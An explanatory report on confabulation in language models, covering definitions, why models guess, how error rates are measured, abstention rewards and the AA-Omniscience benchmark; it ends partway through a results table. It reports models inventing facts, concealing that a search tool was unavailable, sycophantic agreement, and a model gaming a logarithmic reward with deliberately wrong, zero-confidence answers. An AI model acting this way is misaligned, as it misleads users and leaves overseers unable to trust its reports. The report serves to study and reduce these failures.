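# Confabulation in language models: how often it happens, and whether users, markets or rules reduce the harm

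## What confabulation is and how markets or rules could reduce it

Confabulation, more often called hallucination, occurs when a language model presents false or unsupported statements as fact. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a typical case. In April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to summarise a research paper that Illingworth had co-written. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper actually reports on workshops in Manchester and Bristol where people wrote poems about environmental change. The study did not look at memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper.

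The claim was a confabulation because it was false and Claude stated it flatly, with a precise number and no sign of doubt. Saying that it did not know the paper would have been an abstention, which would have been unhelpful but would not have misled anyone.

Developers have reduced such errors but not eliminated them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, lists fabricated information among the reliability failures of current systems and concludes that known techniques do not reduce failures enough for many high-stakes settings. Two kinds of outside pressure might further reduce the errors, or at least the harm. People who receive false answers may stop using or paying for the product. Or a court, a regulator, a contract or a piece of software may set a requirement and impose a consequence for not meeting it.

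### The definition and the quarrel over the word

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the term "confabulation". The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1, 2024) of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* defines this as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. The Profile also includes output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts the model's earlier output in the same context. By this definition, a summary that its source document does not support can be a confabulation even if every sentence in it is true.

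"Hallucination" has a longer history in computing than "confabulation", and its first meaning was positive. According to *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, the word first described software that sharpened low-resolution images of faces by adding detail the input lacked, which is what engineers wanted it to do.

Clinicians dislike the word "hallucination" for these errors because in medicine it means a perception without a stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model perceives nothing, so it cannot misperceive. Patients who confabulate, often people with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, fill gaps in memory with invented details that they typically believe, without meaning to deceive anyone. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also reject "hallucination"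 for errors in generated text. They keep it for speech-recognition software, which sometimes inserts words nobody spoke when the recording is noisy or silent. Unlike a language model, that software has a signal to misread. Benning (2023), in *“Confabulating” instead of “hallucinating” in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?*, adds that calling AI errors hallucinations stigmatises people who do hallucinate.

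The clinical word "confabulation" has its own problems. Smith and colleagues concede that fewer people understand it. NIST notes that commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because they attribute human characteristics to machines. That objection arguably applies to "confabulation" too, since "without intent to deceive" is an odd thing to specify about something that may have no intentions at all. The word does capture the outward pattern of filling a gap with something plausible, and De Boer and colleagues say explicitly that the likeness is limited to behaviour.

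Some researchers have also given "confabulation" narrower technical meanings, two of which are nearly incompatible. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024) defines a confabulation as a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as a random seed. Its example is a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes names the right target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes the wrong one. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for confident errors that survive every rephrasing and sampling setting they try. They would call the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion", because the model can produce the correct answer. The distinction matters for fixing errors, since Kim and colleagues found that existing fixes work far better on semantic illusions than on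 the persistent ones. It matters much less to a reader who has already acted on a wrong answer, so NIST's broad sense is more useful for questions about harm.

### Four ways to arrive at a false sentence

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a model could produce the same false sentence, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." The model may lack accurate information and complete the sentence with something plausible, which is an error about the world. It may have mixed or negative evidence available but still agree with a user who plainly believes in the supplement, because training rewarded agreement. Researchers call this sycophancy. Or the system may pursue an objective that the user's false belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged, which makes the sentence closer to a deliberate lie.

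An answer can also depart from a text the user supplied. This would happen if the user pasted in a trial report that found no benefit, asked for a summary, and received the same sentence as before.

Below, confabulation means either an error about the world or a departure from a supplied document. *HAD* (2025) includes the same two in its definition of hallucination, which is credible output that is either factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context provided. An output can have one fault without the other. A faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake, and a careless summary may add a fact that is true but absent from the source. The two faults also differ in how hard they are to catch, because a checker needs only the document to find a departure from it but must know the answer or look it up to find an error about the world. Illingworth's 27% counts as departures if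 the request included the text of the paper, and as errors about the world if it did not.

Confabulation is easier to separate from lies and sycophancy in a definition than in data, because the wording of the answers can be identical. Shi and colleagues look for the explanation that best fits the evidence, such as whether the output changes when the incentives do. *HACK* (2025) draws on an older distinction between dishonesty, where an answer departs from the model's own internal "beliefs", and non-truthfulness, where the answer is wrong. A test that compares answers with facts measures only non-truthfulness, so published error rates probably include some sycophancy, and nobody can tell how much from the rates alone.

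### How a model produces text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends.

After "The capital of France is", a language model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". When asked for the title of a little-known dissertation, it may spread the probability thinly across hundreds of continuations, but the software still picks one. Each later token has to fit the ones before it, so the result reads like a plausible dissertation title. The basic process has no step that checks the result against the facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the dissertation by Adam Tauman Kalai, who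 co-wrote the paper, and getting three different titles, all wrong.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, whenever it predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The examples don't have labels marking statements as true or false. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech base a statistical explanation of why models guess on this lack of labels.

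Post-training turns the resulting "base model" into an assistant. Developers train it further on selected examples, then reward outputs that people prefer. For mathematics and code, they can reward correct answers. Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know", but it can also discourage this if raters like confident and agreeable answers, because the model will then produce more of them.

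In retrieval, the system searches the web or a database when the model answers and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, so the answer depends on those passages as well as on the weights. This gives the model access to recent facts and the reader links to check. The links do not guarantee grounding, which means that the linked pages support the answer. The search can return the wrong page, the page can be wrong, or the answer can differ from what a correct page says.

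The search can also fail to run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's safety tests, describes giving models tasks that would normally need a search while the search tool was unavailable. OpenAI then counted how often a model's final message didn't disclose that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose this about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Without that disclosure, users may assume an answer came from a search when it came from the model's memory.

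### Why one system can have several error rates

A "hallucination rate" is a fraction, and studies disagree about what the denominator should be. Suppose a system receives ten questions. It replies "I don't know" to four and answers the other six, making five factual claims in each answer. Three of the thirty claims are false.

| What the rate counts | The false claims fall in three different answers | The false claims all fall in one answer |
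|---|---|---|
| Claims | 3 of 30 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Answers, counting "I don't know" as an answer | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Questions attempted | 3 of 6 (50%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |

All six figures are correct, and which one matters depends on how the answer is used. The rate per claim matters to someone who takes a single fact from an answer, but someone who acts on the whole answer needs to know whether any of it is wrong. A system can also improve its rate per answer just by declining more questions.

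Real systems show the same spread. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. The older model gave almost three times as many wrong answers, but the gap is much smaller if we count only the questions each model attempted, where the error rates work out to about 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 76% for o4-mini.

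In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect and 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%, which are about 65% and 78% lower. Responses from gpt-5-thinking held seven or eight claims each, so if its errors had been scattered at random, nearly 30% of responses would have contained at least one, far more than the 4.8% that contained a major one. Either the errors were concentrated in a few responses or most of them were minor. These would affect users very differently, but the error rate per claim can't distinguish between them.

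The rate also depends on the questions. A companion chart, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, covers seven models on three public tests, and one model's rate ranges from 2.3% on the easiest test to 37.7% on the hardest. Developers often choose hard questions on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer factual errors for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts chosen because models tend to fail them. The results are useful for comparing the two models, but OpenAI warns that the rates do not reflect ordinary use.

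Researchers do not even agree on which errors to count in a hallucination rate. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major research venues and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Two papers may therefore both report "hallucination rates" when one counts hedged wrong guesses and the other does not.

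### Two remedies as chains of cause and effect

User rejection means that users or buyers correct, abandon, replace or refuse to pay for a system because it is unreliable. This disciplines a developer only if several things happen in sequence.

For markets to reduce confabulation, somebody has to notice the error. Illingworth, who wrote the summarized paper, did notice, but says the summary alone would have given no clue with anyone else's paper. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers often cannot judge its quality even after using it. The user then has to trace the error to the product. If a consultant's chatbot invents a figure and a newspaper prints it, readers will blame the newspaper. The user also needs an alternative and some way of telling that it errs less. Finally, the person who notices the error has to suffer the harm, or at least answer to someone who does. In NIST's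 example, a confabulated summary of patient records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, which harms a patient who did not choose the software.

The chain does not have to hold for every error, because a few notorious mistakes can damage a product's reputation among people who never saw one. Complaints can also help reduce errors even if no users leave. OpenAI tests new models on conversations that users flagged as containing factual errors, to see whether the models repeat them. But this process covers only errors that users suspected.

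A formal quality constraint is a stated requirement on output or process, with a consequence for failing it. The requirement has to be testable. "Be accurate" is hard to test, but "every source cited must exist" can be tested by looking up each source. A judge, an opponent, a regulator or a program has to check whether the requirement was met, and the consequence has to reach whoever can fix the fault. The developer, the firm that builds the model, can retrain it. The operator, the person or organisation using it for a task, can check the output, restrict the model's use or buy something else. A penalty on the operator changes the model only if the operator can put pressure on the developer. By contrast, NIST's Profile defines confabulation with some care, but its use is voluntary, so an organisation that ignores it faces no penalty under it.

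Each case therefore raises the same practical questions:

- Who could detect the false statement, and did that take expertise or only a lookup?
- Who paid for it: the user, the operator, the developer or some third party?
- Did the loss or the penalty reach anyone able to fix the fault?
- Did the errors become rarer, or did only the harm fall?

A model's error rate and the harm its errors cause can change independently. An operator who checks every answer before using it reduces the harm, even though the model errs as often as before. If a model's error rate halves while its use triples, it produces 50% more false statements.

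## Why language models guess: the account from OpenAI and Georgia Tech

Large language models rarely misspell words, but they do invent dates. In September 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech offered an explanation. They had asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

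The four researchers argue that pretraining makes some false statements likely even if every training document is true, and that post-training fails to remove them because most tests of language models reward guessing. They prove the claim about pretraining as a theorem, but the claim about tests needs experiments because it depends on how developers respond to scores.

### Writing valid text is harder than recognising it

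To write only true statements, a model must in effect reject all the false ones it could have written. Writing should therefore be at least as hard as sorting statements into valid and invalid. The theorem makes this precise by turning a language model into a sorter. It uses these symbols:

- X is a finite set of plausible texts. It splits into V, the valid texts, and E, the errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each. "I don't know" counts as valid.
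- p is the distribution of the training text. The theorem assumes that this text contains no errors, so p(E) = 0.
- p̂ is the model's own distribution over texts, and err = p̂(E) is the probability that the model produces an error.

The sorting test mixes two sources equally. Half the time it draws a text from p, and half the time it picks an error from E, with every error equally likely. The model labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The share of texts it mislabels is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem is:

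err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration in a weak sense. Let T be the set of texts that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between how often the model produces texts from T and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The proof treats the sorter's two possible mistakes separately. If the sorter accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the sorter rejects valid texts, the proof relies on calibration. Suppose the rejected valid texts make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the test. About 30% of a calibrated model's output must then also be texts at or below the 1/|E| threshold. Valid texts can account for only a little of that, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability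 of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

A single unknown birthday shows how tight the bound can be. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. It misclassifies only the right date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No text is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, about 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, about 99.726%.

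We should expect δ to be small in a real model. If the model gave the texts in T too much or too little probability overall, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. OpenAI's data on GPT-4 fit this, since the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and reinforcement learning made it less so.

The proof does not depend on predicting one word at a time or on a particular architecture. It assumes that every text is either clearly valid or clearly an error, but a long biography with one doubtful claim is hard to classify that way. It also assumes that the training data contain no errors. This is unrealistic, but it favours the model, because real data contain mistakes that a model may repeat.

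The sorter can fail because the facts have no pattern to learn, as with birthdays, or because the model represents the problem badly. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten separate trials. The model receives the word as four tokens, "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. A better model can fix this kind of error, but reasoning cannot produce a birthday that was not in the training data.

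### The singleton rate

The researchers use the singleton rate, sr = |S|/N, to estimate how often a base model will have to produce a fact it never saw. N is the number of training examples, and S is the set of questions answered exactly once in the training data.

The method comes from Alan Turing, who estimated how much remains unseen by counting the things seen only once. If 20% of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, roughly 20% of future sightings will probably be of new species. Likewise, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

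In the proof, a model can memorise every birthday in its training data and still have an error rate equal to the lower bound, because all its errors are about people missing from that data. The birthdays that appear only once just indicate how many such people there are, so the result does not mean that models forget facts they saw once.

The full result covers facts that are random, independent of one another and always written the same way. With a probability of at least 99%:

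err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a billion training examples, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so a singleton rate of 20% gives a lower bound of about 19% on the error rate of a perfectly calibrated model. The researchers also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is about equal to the singleton rate, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

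Real models rarely get national capitals wrong, which fits this account because capitals appear in training data many times. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, cites a study by Miao and Kearns that largely corroborates the link between singletons, calibration and errors. The paper also discusses invented references, one of the best-known kinds of confabulation, which the singleton rate fails to explain. Books and articles usually get mentioned in several places, so the singleton rate for references should be low. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

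### Why the theorem does not make confabulation inevitable

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes an error. The theorem allows this because such a model is badly calibrated. In the birthday example, it would always produce text that never appears in the training data, so δ would be 1 and the lower bound on the error rate would fall below zero. The OpenAI preprint gives the less trivial example of a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to anything else. The lower bound therefore applies to base models that imitate their training text, and post-training can reduce an assistant's error rate below it.

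The word "calibration" has two meanings here. In the theorem, it means that the model produces texts about as often as they occur in the training data. In everyday use, it means that a model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. A good assistant can be calibrated in the second sense without being calibrated in the first.

Other researchers have published proofs that hallucination is inevitable for every model. The best known is by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. It uses diagonalization, Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. Xu and colleagues number all computable models and all possible inputs, then define the correct answer to input 0 as something other than what model 0 outputs, the correct answer to input 1 as something other than what model 1 outputs, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong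 on at least one input, and they extend the argument to show that each is wrong on infinitely many. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) calls the input on which a given model must fail its "nemesis" query.

The proof is logically sound, but its result depends on what counts as truth. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the proof and acknowledges that it needs a ground truth defined from outside the list of models. In effect, the prover picks the facts after seeing the models' answers. If a model answers "I don't know" to its nemesis query, the proof still counts it as wrong by defining a different answer as correct. Under this report's definition, however, an honest "I don't know" is not a confabulation.

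The proof also gives no error rate. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a slightly stronger version of the theorem, then argues that practitioners need not worry about it because a model can fail on infinitely many inputs that together almost never come up.

OpenAI replies to the claim that confabulation is inevitable by noting that models can abstain when uncertain. That is true, but determining when to be uncertain is difficult. OpenAI points out that this can be easier for a small model. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one with a little has to judge each case. Abstaining also has a drawback. The preprint cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce some valid text.

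### Why "I don't know" loses on most tests

Models guess when they could abstain, and the researchers blame the way developers grade them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. The same is true for a system with web search when the search doesn't settle the question.

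Nine of the ten widely used tests examined in the preprint gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4 as an unhelpful reply, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

The proposed alternative is to choose a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. Suppose the model's chance of being right is c. The expected score for answering is

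c − (1−c) × t/(1−t)

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, when c(1−t) > (1−c)t, which simplifies to c > t. So answering pays only if the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. For a model that is 60% confident, the choice changes as follows:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
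| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

At t = 0.75, for instance, the calculation is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. (The preprint misprints this penalty as 2, and the *Nature* version has the correct 3.)

Some Indian entrance exams penalise wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. The researchers adapt this old idea by stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would. They also want to change the main tests, such as the programming test SWE-bench, instead of adding more specialised hallucination tests. They think developers will not give up points on widely followed tests to do well on one that few people follow. AA-Omniscience, a public test of factual knowledge, already subtracts points for wrong answers.

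OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, but many developers report only the share correct. When that share is added to the earlier SimpleQA comparison of two OpenAI models, the results also show that accuracy-only rankings don't distinguish wrong answers from unattempted questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
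| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini. But if each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Either model would have done better to abstain on every question, which scores 0.

The comparison doesn't show whether o4-mini guesses more because of how OpenAI graded it, since the models differ in many other ways. Kalai and colleagues later ruled out one possible explanation for the newer model's lower accuracy, that it has less knowledge. They reran the test with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, and o4-mini, the older model, was again more accurate, at 20.6% to 16.0%. Then they told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2%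 for o4-mini, so GPT-5-mini's lower score had come from declining questions.

### What happens when the question states the penalty

The *Nature* version also tests whether grading would discourage a developer from adopting a simple fix. With the fix, a model answers each question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Kalai and colleagues ran this test in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of the time. Each cell below gives the average score per question without the fix and then with it.

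| Model | Accuracy, grading not stated | Correct minus wrong, grading not stated | Correct minus wrong, grading stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The fix reduced errors in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it every time. Stating the penalty in the question helped even without the fix, and that change alone raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22.

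However, the models adjusted too little when the penalties were higher. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the fix, so they would have done better by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues also report that the fix slightly improves accuracy when the question says that errors carry no penalty. The gain is less impressive because they changed the fix for that condition. The model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which would make no sense there. Stating how answers are graded does remove the conflict between accuracy and caution, but partly because it lets the system do something different in each case.

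Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be before it answers. Someone has to choose that threshold for them, and the right choice depends on how much damage a wrong answer would do. For example, an invented weight limit for a lift does more damage than an invented expansion of an acronym.

### Training models to abstain

Training rewards offer a cleaner way to check whether grading causes guessing, because they act on models directly, while tests influence models only through developers' choices. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

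In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with two different rewards. The right-or-wrong reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-way reward differed only in giving 0 for "I don't know", which makes it the penalty rule above with t = 0.5. If the model produces one wrong answer and one abstention, the right-or-wrong reward scores them equally, so the model learns nothing from the difference, while the three-way reward favours the abstention.

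These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on four question-answering tests with retrieved documents:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention, as the OpenAI account predicts. Without retrieved documents, it also raised the model's error rate from 53.1% to 63.3%. With documents, the three-way reward cut errors by almost two thirds, but accuracy was nearly eight points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would therefore rank the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward higher, even though it made more than twice as many errors.

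Other groups have found similar trade-offs. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a training reward that favours admitting uncertainty over giving a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B, trained with this reward, abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. It abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

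*KARL* (2026) shows that the three-way reward can also make a model abstain on nearly everything early in training and never recover. When a weak model's attempts at a hard question are all either wrong answers or abstentions, training pushes it towards abstaining. Once it abstains on every attempt, all the attempts get the same score and the training signal disappears. Wei and colleagues did not see this collapse, so it probably depends on the model and the details of training.

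A more serious problem for the 2025 proposal comes from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with almost exactly the rule from the preprint, stating a random threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1−t) for errors. The model did not learn to use the threshold and abstained about as often whatever t was. It declined too many questions even at t = 0, where abstaining can't raise the score. So a rule that works for grading models may be a poor way to train them.

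What worked better was to have the model state its confidence and let a program apply the threshold afterwards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models this way. Let q be the stated confidence, and let a be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is

a − (q − a)²

A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong one with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong one with zero confidence earns 0. The squared term is the Brier score, long used to grade weather forecasts. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward, 0.36, by reporting 60% confidence. Wu and colleagues showed that rescaling the threshold scores to lie between −1 and 1 and averaging them over all values of t gives this same formula.

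Wu and colleagues measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, when a model could abstain. Their small model gained 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio rose by a factor of about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. The training also carried over to SimpleQA, where the small model's stated confidence was about as well calibrated as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. This supports OpenAI's point that even a model with little knowledge can detect the limits of that knowledge.

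The exact form of the reward matters. Damani and colleagues also tried a logarithmic penalty, which likewise rewards honest confidence but has no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model can avoid this penalty by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and reporting almost no confidence in them. With a 10% chance of being right, an honest attempt has an expected reward of about −0.23, while an answer sure to be wrong, given with zero confidence, gets 0. In a toy task, the model did this on nearly every question, which left it with almost perfect calibration and zero accuracy. With the Brier score, it answered 34.4% of the questions correctly and stayed well calibrated.

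A well-calibrated model can therefore still make many false statements. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about calibration scores on public tests, and add that some users ignore low-confidence warnings. For those users, a wrong answer marked "10% confident" may do as much harm as an unmarked one, and withholding the answer would be safer.

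## A public test that penalises wrong answers: AA-Omniscience

Two months after the researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked for tests that penalise wrong answers, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models for people choosing between them, published one called AA-Omniscience. It measures how often each model makes up an answer when it can't give the right one, which buyers could hardly find out for themselves. If buyers care about this rate, developers have a reason to compete on it.

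Artificial Analysis wanted to change what developers do. Like the OpenAI researchers, it blamed ordinary grading for encouraging guesses in its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It also released 600 of the test's questions to help labs build more factual models.

### How the test works

The original test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each question had a short, exact answer, such as the heat content of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded ambiguous ones. It also tried the questions on models from several developers to make sure they were hard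 enough.

The models answer without web search or other tools. They are instructed to admit when they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Another model then grades the answers. For the coal question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The grading can be strict. In one example from the grader's instructions, "1.5" is incorrect because the full software version number is 1.5.0, though few people would call that answer a confabulation. Hedged guesses are graded more leniently. If a model says it doesn't know and then names two possible answers, the question counts as not attempted.

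Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Jackson and colleagues report three scores:

- Accuracy is c / (c + p + i + a), the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- The Omniscience Index, which the company now calls the Net Score, is 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a). It runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining neither adds nor subtracts anything.
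- The hallucination rate is i / (p + i + a), the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers that were not correct.

The index subtracts as many points for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. This is the threshold rule with t = 0.5. A model that declined every question would score 0, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have put it fourth of the 36 models they tested. They suggest that a later version could halve the penalty.

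### What the hallucination rate leaves out

The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so it isn't the chance that an answer is wrong. Two invented models show the difference. Each is asked 100 questions, and the figures are averages.

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 45 | 60 |
| Wrong | 2.3 | 30 |
| Declined | 52.7 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 2.3 of 55 (4%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
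| Wrong share of the answers it gave | 2.3 of 47.3 (5%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| Net Score | 42.7 | 30 |

A pharmacist checking a maximum dose would want the cautious model. It answers fewer than half the questions, but the pharmacist can look up the rest, and only about one in twenty of its answers is wrong. One in three of the bold model's answers is wrong, and nothing shows which ones. A programmer trying to remember the name of a setting might prefer the bold model, because a wrong name will fail as soon as the program runs and the programmer can then try another. In general, the bold model is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 54% of the benefit from a right one.

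A low hallucination rate does not mean that a model answers most questions correctly. The cautious model above has a rate of 4.2% and leaves more than half the questions unanswered. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Google's model hallucinates "4.2% of the time", which readers could easily take to mean that it is right the other 95.8% of the time.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 30, for a rate of 25%. If an improved version correctly answers 20 of the questions the model declined and still gets 10 wrong, the rate doubles to 50%, because those 20 questions are no longer in the denominator.

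### Results from November 2025 to late 2026

At launch, only three models scored above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, although GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 answered more questions correctly. Larger models tended to answer more questions correctly but were not consistently less prone to guess. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 26, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko.

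In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set. According to its methodology, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and leaves out the 600 that the company had made public, as well as those that had become too easy. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Models scored two points lower on average on the new version (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the change of questions does not explain the rise in scores.

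The table tracks some of the leading models. Its figures for late 2026 come from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and from its current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model and effort setting | Version | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Net Score |
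|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 48% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 1 | about 59% | 92% | about 38% | about 21 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 1 | 63% | 51% | about 19% | 43 |
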